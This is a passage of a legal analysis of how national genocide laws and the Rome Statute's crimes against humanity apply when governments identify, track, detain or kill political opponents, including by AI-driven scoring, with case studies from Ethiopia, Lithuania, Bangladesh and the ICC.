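Countries can define genocide more broadly in their own law than the Convention does. Ethiopia, Lithuania and Colombia name political groups in their criminal codes, and France protects any group that its attackers single out by an "arbitrary criterion". Bangladesh and Côte d'Ivoire used to protect political groups too, but both have gone back to the Convention's four protected groups. Courts in Ethiopia and Lithuania have convicted people under the wider definitions. All these laws require intent to destroy the group, so a government that only identifies and tracks its opponents does not break them.

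### What the statutes cover

Article V of the Convention obliges parties to pass laws against genocide, and nothing in the treaty forbids them to punish more than Article II covers. Lithuania's Supreme Court said so in 2005, when a defendant complained that the national definition was too wide. A broader national definition does not bind other states, however. Under Article VII, a suspect cannot resist extradition for genocide by claiming it was a political offence, but other states have accepted that rule only for the four groups the Convention protects.

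| Country | Groups protected beyond the Convention's four | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Political groups, and groups defined by colour | Political groups since 1957, kept in the 2005 code |
| Lithuania | Social and political groups | Since 1998 |
| Colombia | Political groups | Since 2000 |
| France | Any group defined by another arbitrary criterion | Since 1994 |
| Bangladesh | None now | Political groups from 1973 to 2024 |
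| Côte d'Ivoire | None now | Political groups from 1981 to 2019 |

Poland's criminal code also protects political groups from genocide, along with people who share a worldview. Uruguay's 2006 law protects both political groups and trade unions.

Ethiopia's Article 269, reproduced in CJAD's *Criminal Code 2005* (2005), applies to anyone who organises, orders or carries out the listed acts in order to destroy a political group. Those acts include causing members to disappear. They also include forcibly moving or dispersing people, although the Convention's drafters voted down a similar proposal in 1948. Lithuania's Article 99 also covers deportation, according to CJAD's *Genocide*.

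Colombia's Congress first protected only political groups that acted "within the law". The Constitutional Court struck out that condition in 2001, and its judgment *C-488/09* (2009) quotes Article 101 with those words in brackets. The deletion matters because governments often outlaw a movement before they attack it. If Russia had a law with Colombia's original wording, its 2021 ban on Alexei Navalny's organisations would have removed their members' protection.

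The Colombian law is most closely associated with the Unión Patriótica, a left-wing party founded in 1985, but it came too late for most of the party's victims. Paramilitaries and state agents killed thousands of its members, most of them before 2000. In *Political genocide in Colombia*, Castañeda Durán therefore considers whether courts could treat the earlier killings as genocide against a national group, as Spanish judges did with the killings in Argentina. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Colombia responsible for exterminating the party in a judgment published in January 2023, but that court rules on human rights violations by states and cannot convict anyone.

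France's Article 211-1 has the widest wording. It covers the Convention's four groups and any other group that the attackers define by an arbitrary criterion, and it requires a concerted plan to destroy the group in whole or in part. A political party would seem to qualify, and so might people who share nothing except a high score in a police database. It is unclear how courts would read "arbitrary", because a government that killed its opponents would argue that it chose them for threatening the state. The best-known convictions under the article are of Rwandans who took part in the genocide of the Tutsi, a group the Convention already protects, so judges did not need to rely on the "arbitrary criterion" wording.

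Bangladesh wrote its law in 1973 to try people for atrocities in the 1971 war of independence. Its definition of genocide followed the Convention's, except that it added political groups and printed "such as" in place of "as such" (*Religion and Genocide*, Opinio Juris, 2022). In August 2024, mass protests overthrew the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, after her security forces had killed hundreds of people. The interim government called the killings genocide and removed political groups from the definition, in a set of changes that a prosecutor presented as meeting international standards (*ICT Act is now internationally compliant after the amendments, says prosecutor Tamim*, bdnews24.com, 2024). Parliament made the interim government's decrees on the tribunal permanent law in April 2026 (*JS passes bills to turn ordinances into laws*, BSS, 2026).

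The interim government thus gave up the clause that would have best supported its own accusation. The country's International Crimes Tribunal, a national court despite its name, convicted Hasina in her absence of crimes against humanity. In July 2026 prosecutors charged 41 people with crimes against humanity and genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh fair trial concerns at tribunal* (2026). Prosecutors accuse two of them, both journalists, of helping to cover up killings at a 2013 protest by the Islamist movement Hefazat-e-Islam. Because the amended law no longer treats destroying a political group as genocide, prosecutors would have to show that the killers meant to destroy a religious group.

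Côte d'Ivoire made the same change more quietly when it replaced its 1981 code with the *Loi portant code pénal* in 2019. Article 136 of the new code follows the Convention almost word for word, and Article 137 lists persecution on political grounds among crimes against humanity. Both crimes carry life imprisonment, so an Ivorian court could impose the same sentence for persecuting an opposition party as for genocide.

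### The conviction of Mengistu

Mengistu Haile Mariam led the Derg, the military committee that deposed Ethiopia's emperor in 1974. During the Red Terror of 1977 and 1978, the Derg's forces and armed neighbourhood associations killed tens of thousands of suspected opponents. Many were young supporters of the Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Party, a rival Marxist movement. Killers and victims often shared an ethnicity and a religion, which would have made a charge under Article II very difficult.

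Rebels drove Mengistu out in 1991, and the trial of the Derg's leaders opened in 1994. The defendants argued that they could not be charged with genocide against a political group because the Convention does not protect political groups. The court rejected this in 1995, holding that the treaty sets a minimum and that Ethiopia was free to protect more people. The prosecution also didn't need a new law, because the 1957 code had been in force throughout the Red Terror and already treated destroying a political group as genocide.

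Proving the intent was easier than in most genocide trials. The Derg had announced its aim in public, and at a rally in Addis Ababa in April 1977 Mengistu smashed bottles of red liquid to show what awaited the enemies of the revolution. The evidence also included signed execution orders. In December 2006 the Federal High Court voted two to one to convict Mengistu in his absence, along with dozens of former officials. He received a life sentence, which the Supreme Court raised to death in 2008. Zimbabwe, where he had taken refuge, refused to hand him over.

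The dissenting judge thought the Derg's own decrees had removed the protection of political groups that opposed the revolution, and would have convicted the defendants of aggravated homicide instead. The majority was right to reject this, since otherwise a government could legalise the destruction of its opponents by decree. But the dissent shows a weakness in relying on national law, because the government most likely to destroy a party can also amend its own criminal code, while it cannot amend an international rule.

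Calling the crimes genocide also had practical consequences in Ethiopia. Article 28 of the constitution, quoted in *Domestic application of international criminal law*, bars time limits and amnesties for genocide and similar crimes, and allows the head of state only to commute death sentences to life imprisonment. In 2011, the president commuted the death sentences of 23 former Derg officials to life imprisonment.

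### Lithuania's partisans and the European Court

Lithuania applied its wider law to crimes committed half a century earlier. The Soviet Union retook the country from Germany in 1944, and partisans fought Soviet rule from the forests into the 1950s. Soviet authorities deported more than 200,000 people to camps or to Siberia, where about 50,000 died, according to International Law Blog's *Drelingas v. Lithuania (N. 28859/16)* (2020). On 9 April 1992, Lithuania joined the Genocide Convention and its parliament passed a retroactive law that classed the killing, torture and deportation of Lithuania's inhabitants under German and Soviet occupation as genocide. Parliament added social and political groups to the definition in 1998.

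In 2004 a Lithuanian court convicted Vytautas Vasiliauskas of genocide against a political group for his part in a Soviet operation that killed two partisan brothers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Vasiliauskas v. Lithuania* (2015) recounts the case. Vasiliauskas was a 22-year-old officer of the Soviet security service when he took part in the operation on 2 January 1953. An informant had led the service to the brothers' bunker in a forest. The brothers opened fire, and the Soviet force shot them both dead. Vasiliauskas received 500 roubles. The Lithuanian court also convicted the informant as an accessory, and it suspended both prison sentences because of the defendants' health.

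Vasiliauskas complained to the European Court under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. Lithuania had no law against genocide before 1992, so his conviction could stand only if international law in 1953 had already made his conduct genocide. He added that Lithuania's own genocide law did not cover political groups between 1992 and 1998 either. The judges found that treaty law in 1953 did not include political groups, according to the American Society of International Law. They could not say with enough clarity that customary law did, according to a Lithuanian ruling translated by Liberties, a civil liberties network.

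Lithuania's other argument was that the partisans also belonged to the national group. Its Court of Appeal had acknowledged in 2004 that "political" was not a very precise label, because the partisans were also representatives of the Lithuanian nation. But the national courts had not explained why the partisans formed a significant part of that nation, and the European Court ruled for Vasiliauskas by one vote. Lithuania's Constitutional Court had held in March 2014 that retroactive prosecution for genocide against political groups violated the rule of law. Prosecutors considered reopening the case after the Constitutional Court's decision, but concluded that a new interpretation of the law was not a new fact.

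Stanislovas Drėlingas had worked in a division that monitored the leaders of the underground. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Drėlingas v. Lithuania* (2019), the KGB recruited thirty agents in 1956 to find Adolfas Ramanauskas, the last commander of the partisans. One agent reported that Ramanauskas and his wife, also a partisan, would spend the night of 11 October at the agent's house in Kaunas. Two teams of six officers waited in cars on different streets. Drėlingas was on one team, but the couple walked into the street where the other was waiting, so he did not physically seize them. Interrogators tortured Ramanauskas almost to death, and a Soviet court had him shot the following year. His wife was sent to a camp in Siberia.

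A regional court convicted Drėlingas in March 2015 as an accessory to genocide against what it called a "national-ethnic-political group". After the *Vasiliauskas* judgment, the Supreme Court explained that the partisans had mattered to the whole nation because they had obstructed deportations and other repression of civilians. The European Court accepted this reasoning in 2019 and upheld the conviction.

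The two results therefore differed because the Lithuanian judges gave different reasons. The law of genocide had not changed between 1953 and 1956, and the partisans had the same relationship to the nation in both years. Adding political groups to the Lithuanian code helped neither prosecution. A parliament can widen the definition of genocide only for future acts, so the European Court would not apply the addition to acts committed decades earlier. The Supreme Court no longer needed the addition once it had tied the partisans to a group that the Convention protects.

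The second ruling is harder to defend than the first. A KGB officer in 1956 could hardly have foreseen an explanation that Lithuanian judges worked out sixty years later. Drėlingas knew that prisoners like Ramanauskas faced torture and death, but that knowledge supports a charge of complicity in murder at least as well as one of genocide. The words "as such" are also a problem, because the KGB hunted Ramanauskas for leading the resistance, while Lithuanians who served the Soviet state, including Drėlingas himself, were safe. Berster's *The Soviet Crackdown on Lithuanian Partisan Movements (1946–1956)* calls the Soviet campaign a borderline case but concludes that it fell short of genocide.

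Estonia prosecuted much the same conduct as Lithuania but charged it as crimes against humanity, so its prosecutors, unlike Lithuania's, did not have to prove that the victims belonged to a protected group. Its courts convicted Vladimir Penart, a former Soviet security official, of organising the killing of people who were hiding in the woods in 1953 and 1954. The European Court rejected his complaint about retroactive punishment in 2006.

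### Should the international definition change?

Benjamin Whitaker's 1985 report to the United Nations recommended extending the definition of genocide to political groups and to groups defined by sex or sexual orientation. He thought that excluding political groups let governments exterminate any group and use politics as the excuse. The UN body of experts that had commissioned the report took note of it but adopted neither the wider definition nor the optional protocol he proposed.

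Beth Van Schaack, an American lawyer who later served as US ambassador for global criminal justice, argued in *The Crime of Political Genocide* (1997) that no amendment was necessary. Her argument has four steps:

1. The ban on genocide binds every state, whether or not it has joined the Convention, and no treaty can override it.
2. The ban is older than the Convention, and the General Assembly's 1946 resolution counted political groups among the victims.
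3. The delegates of 1948 left those groups out as a political bargain, which limited the treaty but not the underlying rule.
4. A court that is not tied to the treaty's wording should therefore apply the wider rule.

The third step is the weak one. Customary law depends on what states do and what they accept as binding, and most evidence since 1948 suggests that it does not protect political groups. States copied Article II into the statutes of the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals and then, in 1998, into the Rome Statute. Vasiliauskas told the European Court that Lithuania's delegates had argued unsuccessfully for a wider definition when states were setting up the ICC. Bangladesh and Côte d'Ivoire have since dropped political groups from laws that Van Schaack's argument could have relied on. If customary law had protected these groups in 1953, Lithuania would probably have won.

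David Nersessian agrees with her that the omission is a serious gap but does not think customary law has filled it. In *Genocide and Political Groups* (2010) he proposes a separate international crime of destroying a political group. He thinks crimes against humanity and war crimes are inadequate substitutes because neither is directed at the destruction of a group. Suppose a government murders all 300 members of a small party. A court could convict the killers of 300 murders, and of a crime against humanity if the attack was widespread or systematic, but neither conviction would be for destroying the party. A separate crime would punish that destruction without changing the Convention, and would avoid the argument over whether the word "genocide" should cover political groups.

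William Schabas would leave the definition of genocide unchanged, although he appeared as counsel for Lithuania in the *Vasiliauskas* case. He reads the four protected groups together, as overlapping terms for roughly what earlier treaties called national minorities. On that reading, a political party is a different kind of group, and leaving it out was not an accident. He also thinks crimes against humanity now cover political victims, so he sees little to gain from a change.

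Bangladesh is a further reason for caution. Hasina's government set up the tribunal in 2010 to try her opponents' allies for crimes in the 1971 war, and her successors are now using it against her party. Human Rights Watch criticised the earlier trials for political bias and now finds near-identical passages in many prosecution witness statements. A wider definition of genocide would let prosecutors in a court like this bring another grave charge against a defeated party. But this is a better argument for fair trials than for a narrow definition, because the tribunal can already impose the death penalty for crimes against humanity, and it has sentenced 16 people to death since Hasina fell.

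Nersessian's proposal is legally the most convincing of the three because it gives future defendants fair notice and does not require judges to find a customary rule that most states have declined to follow. Its value depends on whether existing crimes leave political victims as unprotected as he believes.

### Identifying and tracking under the wider laws

Suppose a government subject to Ethiopia's code builds a system that scores citizens for sympathy with a banned party and tracks the highest scorers through their phones, but nobody on the list has yet been harmed. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone committed one of the acts in Article 269, which do not include compiling a list. The prosecutor would also have to prove an intent to destroy the party's supporters, and governments watch their opponents for many lesser purposes, such as frightening them or keeping them away from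 a demonstration. The Moscow police who stopped known protesters in the metro released them within eighteen hours, which is strong evidence against an intent to destroy.

Conspiracy laws can make people criminally liable earlier. Ethiopia's code punishes people who plan genocide together, so messages between officials could be enough if they showed that the list was for killing. Côte d'Ivoire's Article 142 punishes conspiracy to commit, permit or support genocide or a crime against humanity with life imprisonment, and a firm agreement between two people is enough. Because the article also covers political persecution, an Ivorian official who agreed to build a register for that purpose could be guilty before anyone used it, even though the country no longer treats destroying a political party as genocide.

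Once killings begin, the people who did the tracking may be guilty too. Lithuania's Supreme Court held that taking part in a killing includes "setting up conditions" for it, as the informant who showed the security service the brothers' bunker had done. The court that tried Drėlingas thought that people who followed the couple and blocked the nearby streets had helped to arrest them. Phone location data could now replace much of what the KGB's thirty agents did. By the Lithuanian courts' reasoning, an officer who passed a phone's location to an arrest team, knowing that its prisoners were put to death, would be an accessory. The officer would not be complicit in genocide if the prisoners were released the next morning.

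Since 2024, a prosecutor in Bangladesh could bring such cases for political victims only by charging a crime other than genocide. The country's law might otherwise be the best suited to them. The section on liability in *The International Crimes (Tribunals) Act, 1973* (1973) covers anyone who knowingly provides the means for a crime, and the Act's current text extends to intelligence agencies, which it defines by their work of collecting, analysing and exploiting information.

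France's law is best suited to a group that exists only in a database. People whom a model rates above 0.8 are not a protected group under the Convention, but a French court could consider whether the score was an arbitrary criterion, without having to find that they shared a language or religion. The court would still have to find a killing or another listed act, and a concerted plan to destroy the group.

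Even a wider law that fits the facts has to be enforced. Ethiopia tried Mengistu after rebels overthrew him, and Lithuania tried Soviet officers after it regained independence. In both countries the old regime's files helped convict its officials. The judges who convicted Drėlingas rejected his claim that he had missed the operation, partly because the KGB recorded everything its officers did and its files did not mention his absence. Later prosecutors could use a surveillance system's logs in the same way, unless the officials who ran it deleted them first.

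## Do crimes against humanity cover the targeting of political opponents?

Crimes against humanity cover the murder, imprisonment and persecution of political opponents, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone wanted to destroy the opposition as a group. But under the Rome Statute, persecution counts only when it is connected to another serious crime, so scoring and tracking opponents alone probably falls outside the definition. The International Criminal Court (ICC) also has no ordinary jurisdiction over most of the governments with the worst records of targeting opponents.

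### From Nuremberg to Rome

Article 6(c) of the Nuremberg Charter, which the Allies signed in August 1945, defined crimes against humanity to include murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and other inhumane acts against civilians, as well as persecutions on "political, racial or religious grounds". The Soviet Union was one of the signatories, but three years later it opposed protecting political groups in the Genocide Convention. Signing the Charter carried little legal risk for the Allies, because the tribunal could try only people who had acted for the European Axis countries.

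In their 1946 judgment, the Nuremberg judges had no doubt that the Nazis had murdered political opponents in Germany before the war and held many others in concentration camps. They still declined to call this a crime against humanity, because the Charter required a link to war and the prosecution had not proved one.

Later definitions all kept political persecution but changed the link.

| Text | What it required besides the acts themselves |
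|---|---|
| Nuremberg Charter, 1945 | A connection with aggressive war or war crimes |
| Control Council Law No. 10, 1945, for trials in occupied Germany | No such connection in the text |
| Statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal, 1993 | An armed conflict |
| Statute of the Rwanda tribunal, 1994 | A widespread or systematic attack on civilians on national, political, ethnic, racial or religious grounds |
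| Rome Statute, 1998 | A widespread or systematic attack on civilians; for persecution, also a connection with another crime |

National courts helped to establish that political opponents can be victims of crimes against humanity. In the case of Klaus Barbie, the wartime Gestapo chief in Lyon, France's highest criminal court held in 1985 that these crimes could include acts against opponents of a regime seeking ideological domination, whatever form their opposition took. Prosecutors could therefore charge Barbie over the deportation of Resistance members as well as Jews.

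When governments agreed to create a permanent court in 1998, they accepted a protection for political groups that they had refused in 1948, but they attached conditions. The Court can normally act only where a state has joined, prosecutors must prove a policy behind the attack, and persecution must be connected to another crime. These conditions preserve much of the freedom to suppress internal disturbances that Iran's delegate had wanted governments to keep.

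### What prosecutors must prove

Article 7 of the Rome Statute requires an attack on a civilian population, but the attack need not be military. It is a course of conduct, in peace or in war, in which people repeatedly commit acts listed in the Statute. The listed acts are murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, imprisonment, torture, sexual violence, persecution, enforced disappearance, apartheid and other inhumane acts of similar gravity. Surveillance is not listed, so a police force that flags 100,000 people has not yet committed an act that Article 7 covers, unless the surveillance itself amounts to persecution.

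The victims must be civilians. Supporting an opposition party does not make someone a fighter, so in a war the government's unarmed opponents remain protected civilians, and deliberately attacking them is also a war crime. The striking teacher in Myanmar is a civilian, but a member of an armed resistance unit generally is not. Soldiers may lawfully attack such a member, though they may not torture him once they have captured him.

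The attack must also be widespread, which refers to its scale, or systematic, which refers to its organisation. A targeting system that applies the same rule every day and sends the results to the same police units is strong evidence of organisation. Individual acts within the attack can be small. *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, points out that a single cyber operation can be a crime against humanity if it forms part of a wider attack.

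A state or organisation's policy must lie behind the attack, which excludes crimes by people who act on their own. The policy need not be written down, but prosecutors must prove it. They failed to do so in the case of Laurent Gbagbo, who refused to accept defeat in Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 presidential election. Prosecutors accused his forces of attacking perceived supporters of his rival. ICC judges acquitted him in January 2019, and the majority found that the pattern of violence did not establish a policy of attacking civilians. Software could make this element easier to prove, because somebody has to specify what it looks for. A contract for a list of opposition members is better evidence of a policy than a series of shootings. Chatham House doubts whether customary law requires a policy, so some national courts might not ask for one.

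The accused must know that the act is part of the attack, but need not know every detail of the plan. AI-enabled targeting complicates this requirement for low-ranking officers. The Moscow police who stopped the journalist Ivanov in the metro did not know why the system had flagged him. Such an officer could plausibly say that he thought the stop was routine, at least until he had made many of them. The officials who put Ivanov's photograph in the database had no such excuse.

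### Persecution and its connection to other crimes

Persecution, unlike most crimes against humanity, depends on why the attacker chose the victim. The Rome Statute defines it as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of a group's identity, and lists political grounds first among the prohibited reasons. In a case about jailed dissidents, for example, prosecutors must show that police jailed them for opposing the government, which officials sometimes admit.

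For surveillance, the harder question is how severe the deprivation must be, and no ICC judgment has settled it. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a deprivation was as grave as the other crimes against humanity, and they considered acts together as well as individually. By that standard, a system that records where a woman goes and whom she calls might be severe enough if she loses her job and her freedom to travel as a result, but a camera alert that leads to nothing would not.

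Persecution must be connected to another act on the Article 7 list or to another crime within the Court's jurisdiction, such as a war crime. This requirement is a remnant of the Nuremberg link to war. Some delegations at Rome feared that without it the Court would have to deal with every discriminatory law or practice. Because persecution is itself on the list, one act of persecution might appear to satisfy the requirement for another. Judges are unlikely to accept this reading, because it would leave the requirement with almost no effect and because under the Statute they must resolve ambiguities in a definition in favour of the accused.

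In its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), however, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor took the view that only the persecution as a whole must be factually linked to at least one other act or crime. Prosecutors would not have to link each violation of rights to a murder or an arrest.

The ICC's statute requires persecution to be connected to another act or crime that the statute covers. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2000 that customary law has no such requirement, and Germany left it out of its 2002 code of international crimes. A German prosecutor could therefore, in principle, charge political persecution that the ICC could not, but would still have to prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

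### The ICC Prosecutor's policy on digital crimes

On 3 December 2025 the Prosecutor's Office issued its final policy on cyber-enabled crimes, which are Rome Statute crimes committed or assisted by digital means. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) calls it the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to the effect of new technologies on its work. The policy creates no new crimes and, according to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*, does not expand the Court's jurisdiction.

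In the final text, the Office undertakes to treat digital cases "on an equal basis with other types of criminality", according to GMA Integrated News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*. It is prepared to pursue people who help with a crime as well as those who carry it out, whether or not the crime itself is digital. This matters for AI-enabled targeting because a model that ranks suspects usually assists an arrest or killing that officers carry out themselves. ASIL reports that the policy also addresses AI's potential to facilitate international crimes and the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. The Court cannot try companies, but the Office may warn their staff that they could be involved in a crime, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025).

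According to the March 2025 draft, intrusive electronic surveillance could be the conduct that makes up persecution, whether or not domestic law permits it. A system working exactly as its owner intended could still be the means of a crime. Marko Milanovic led the drafting as the Prosecutor's special adviser. The Office marked the text as provisional, and Milanovic explained in Lawfare that his team would revise it after consultation, so the draft is evidence of how the prosecutors reasoned, not of their settled position.

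The Nuremberg Charter applied to crimes against humanity "whether or not in violation of the domestic law" of the country concerned, since the Nazis had made much of their persecution legal. That reasoning is sound whether or not later texts kept the wording. A government that passes a law allowing it to monitor every member of an opposition party cannot use that law as a defence.

To illustrate persecution by surveillance, the draft described a campaign against an ethnic and religious group, with mass monitoring of every aspect of its daily life. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used almost the same example in its response, and Chatham House used an ethnic minority in one example and women in another. A political party would fit equally well, because Article 7 gives every ground the same weight. The choice of examples still matters a little, since investigators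 who expect persecution to be ethnic may look for that kind first.

### What rights groups objected to

Rights groups broadly welcomed the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Comments on the International Criminal Court Office of the Prosecutor* (2025) began with the parts the group wanted the final policy to keep. EFF and Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, called the draft a strong and positive contribution, then proposed changes paragraph by paragraph.

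Their main worry was that a policy against digital crimes could help governments that use cybercrime laws to silence people. ARTICLE 19's *Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) warned that measures against cybercrime have often targeted journalists and human rights defenders. EFF wanted the Office's investigations and use of digital evidence to respect privacy and free expression.

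The objection has force because the Office needs cooperation from national police. The draft distinguished crimes under the Statute from ordinary cybercrime such as hacking or fraud, but it also saw value in sharing skills with cybercrime investigators. In some countries, the units that investigate cybercrime also monitor activists. Training them to extract data from phones could help convict torturers, but it could also help those units find new victims for them. The legal distinction doesn't remove that risk, which depends largely on which governments the Office chooses to work with.

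### The Mexican study

Lindsay Freeman's Just Security article, *Persecution by Other Means* (2026), treats Mexico as the first test of the policy. It discusses a study by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that the Mexican government's actions against journalists between 2018 and 2024 could justify an investigation for persecution. Romero Puga (2026), in *Enemigos del Estado*, writes that the study documented a sustained campaign of public disparagement, harassment and surveillance, with occasional physical violence, against journalists and human rights defenders.

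Mexico belongs to the ICC, so the Court's jurisdiction is not the main difficulty. Al Calor Político's *Plantean investigar persecución contra periodistas y defensores en sexenio de AMLO* (2026) reports that the study also documented 337 killings. Those deaths could supply the connection that persecution requires, but only if prosecutors could link them to the same campaign. Criminal gangs kill many Mexican journalists, often for reasons of their own, and a president's insults at a press conference do not prove that the state had a policy of attacking the people he insulted. A case built on surveillance and harassment would have to overcome the same problem that Gbagbo's prosecutors faced.

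### People whom the software flags by mistake

Suppose that a country has ten million adults, of whom 1%, or 100,000, belong to an opposition party. The government builds a model from citizens' messages and contacts. It flags 90% of the party's members and 5% of everyone else:

- 90% of 100,000 members is 90,000 people.
- 5% of the 9,900,000 other adults is 495,000 people.
- The list therefore contains 585,000 people, of whom about 15% are members.

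Most of the people the model flags are not members, because members are rare, even though the model sounds accurate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would still put 99,000 non-members on the list, more than the 90,000 members.

The 495,000 are probably victims of persecution too if the government mistreats them as opponents. Under the ICC's Elements of Crimes, a text that helps judges apply the Statute, one test is whether the perpetrator targeted someone because of a group's identity. A mistake about the victim does not change the perpetrator's reason. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges reasoned the same way in 2003, when they said that mistreating a Serb whom the perpetrator mistook for a Muslim could still be persecution.

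ICC prosecutors have treated attacks on political opponents as crimes against humanity. In two cases arising from Kenya's disputed 2007 election, judges confirmed charges of persecuting people the attackers believed supported the rival party, though neither case reached a verdict. In October 2017 judges allowed an investigation in Burundi into crimes against people who opposed the ruling party or seemed to.

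In October 2025 the ICC convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a former leader of the Janjaweed militia in Darfur, on 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Prosecutors had charged him with persecution on political as well as ethnic and gender grounds, because his forces assumed Fur men were rebels or rebel supporters. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, reports that he was sentenced to 20 years in December. The UN commission of 2005 had been unable to find a government policy of genocide in the same campaign.

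In Duch's case in 2012, however, the appeal judges at the Cambodian court held that a victim of persecution must actually belong to a discernible group that the attacker had targeted. They also read "political" widely enough to include people with certain convictions and whole social classes. On their approach, many of the 495,000 would not count as victims of persecution, but some still would, because they sympathise with the party without having joined it.

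The Yugoslavia tribunal's view is better. Under the Cambodian judges' rule, a government that used a less accurate model would persecute a smaller share of the people it harmed, and prosecutors would have to repeat the government's inquiry into each victim's politics. The stricter view has some merit when officials stop caring whether the list is right. If they know that 85% of the people on it are not party members but act against everyone to be sure of catching those who are, their reason is still political. If they seize people from the list at random to frighten the whole country, it is hard to say which group they are persecuting, and prosecutors would do better to rely on crimes that do not require a political reason.

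### Watching, jailing and killing

If the police only watch the 585,000 people, the ICC almost certainly has no case. The surveillance would have to count as persecution, which must be connected with another crime, and here there is none. Prosecutors might turn to "other inhumane acts", which, according to the draft policy, could cover leaking someone's psychiatric or reproductive health records. But that crime requires great suffering or serious injury to health, and people who do not know the police are watching them will seldom suffer in that way. Secret surveillance may therefore be harder to prosecute than surveillance that officials advertise to frighten people. This is the real gap in Article 7 for political opponents, but a protected group would face it too, because the connection requirement applies to every kind of persecution.

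If the police pick 2,000 people at random from the list and hold them for months without charge or trial, about 308 will be members of the party and 1,692 will not. All 2,000 are victims of the crime against humanity of imprisonment if the detentions form part of the attack. That crime does not depend on the victims' politics, so the software's error rate does not matter.

The detentions also supply the missing connection to another listed crime, so prosecutors could charge the whole campaign as persecution, including the surveillance of people who were never arrested. Judges would still have to find that the surveillance was severe, and they would probably do so more readily for someone who lost a job or stopped travelling than for someone who never learned of the list. The stops in the Moscow metro lasted hours at most, which is probably too short to count as imprisonment under Article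 7. A prosecutor would have to show that the stops belonged to a campaign that also included long prison sentences or other listed crimes.

If the police kill 500 people from the list, each death is murder, and together the killings may amount to extermination, the crime of mass killing. The victims of extermination need only belong to a "population", not a particular kind of group, so the crime covers political massacres as well as ethnic ones. At the same random rate, only about 77 of the dead would be party members, but the mistakes would again not help the killers.

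These charges partly answer Nersessian's complaint that crimes against humanity do not deal with the destruction of a political group. A conviction for persecution would identify the party as the target, because the Rome Statute describes persecution as a crime against an identifiable group, but it would not record the aim of destroying the party. The sentence could still be the same as for genocide, since the ICC can impose up to 30 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases, for either crime.

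### Where the Court cannot reach

States are still negotiating a general treaty on crimes against humanity. Until they agree on one, no treaty obliges a government to prosecute or extradite someone solely for political persecution. A state that has joined only the Genocide Convention would have to extradite someone accused of exterminating a religious minority, subject to its own extradition laws, but could shelter someone accused of exterminating members of a political party.

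The ICC had 125 member states in July 2026, according to *ICC member states decide fate of embattled prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), an AFP report. Non-members include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Myanmar, China, the United States, India and Turkey. The UN Security Council can refer a non-member's crimes to the Court, as it did for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but Russia and China can veto any referral of themselves or their allies.

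The Court sometimes has jurisdiction over a non-member's officials, because it can act when part of a crime takes place on a member's territory. Judges relied on this rule to authorise an investigation into the deportation of Rohingya from Myanmar to Bangladesh. Lithuania used the same reasoning in September 2024, when it asked the Prosecutor to look into Belarus's treatment of opponents who had fled across the border.

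Exiles might benefit as well. The draft policy cites a 2024 ruling in a case that Bahraini dissidents brought against Bahrain, in which the English Court of Appeal held that manipulating a computer in Britain from abroad is an act inside Britain. By that logic, an agent in a non-member state who hacks an exile's phone in Berlin acts partly in Germany, which is a member. The Office did not expect to claim jurisdiction where data merely passed through a member's cables. Even when the phone is in a member state, prosecutors would still have to connect the hacking to a wider attack on civilians and, for persecution, to another crime.

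Even where it has jurisdiction, the Court takes only cases of sufficient gravity. Under the draft policy, gravity depended on a crime's scale, nature, manner and impact, and the Court's cases usually involved serious harm to large numbers of people. Surveillance of 585,000 citizens is vast in scale but may leave no visible injury. Pircher (2025), in *The OTP's Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, points out that mass surveillance stifles people's ability to act politically, a harm that a count of injuries would miss. That harm should count towards gravity, because everyone is affected when a population is too frightened to organise. The Office must still weigh each case against massacres that need the same staff, and CADE knew of no public ICC case centred on digital crimes when the policy appeared.

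The Court has little spare capacity. Its prosecutor, Karim Khan, stepped back from his duties in May 2025 to contest an allegation of sexual assault, which he denies, and the member states met in July 2026 to decide his future. The Court itself is now under sanctions, following earlier sanctions against its elected officials. ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions* describes the sanctions as an attempt to impede the Court's independent work.

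National courts can act where the ICC cannot, and Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* urges them to use the policy as a guide. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity. He had overseen the torture of thousands of detainees in a Damascus prison, many of them suspected opponents of the government. Syria had never joined the ICC, but Germany could try Raslan because its law covers such crimes wherever they happen and he had moved there as a refugee.

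## Who is criminally responsible when software selects the targets?

Anwar Raslan was guilty of torturing prisoners because he ran the unit that did it, whether or not he beat any himself. International criminal law has long dealt with crimes divided among many people, and software adds another step. No court can try a model, so courts must decide which people are responsible for the targets it selects. A leader who orders a campaign against opponents gains no defence by letting a model choose the victims. The officers who act on its lists and the engineers who maintain it are harder to convict, because they may know little beyond their own part.

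Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists the ways of taking part in a crime, and Article 28 covers superiors who fail to stop their subordinates' crimes. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, so a person must want a result or be aware that it will follow "in the ordinary course of events".

| Person | Likely form of liability | What prosecutors must prove about the person's mind |
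|---|---|---|
| Leader who orders the campaign | Ordering the crime, or committing it through others: Article 25(3)(a) and (b) | Intent, or awareness that the crimes will follow |
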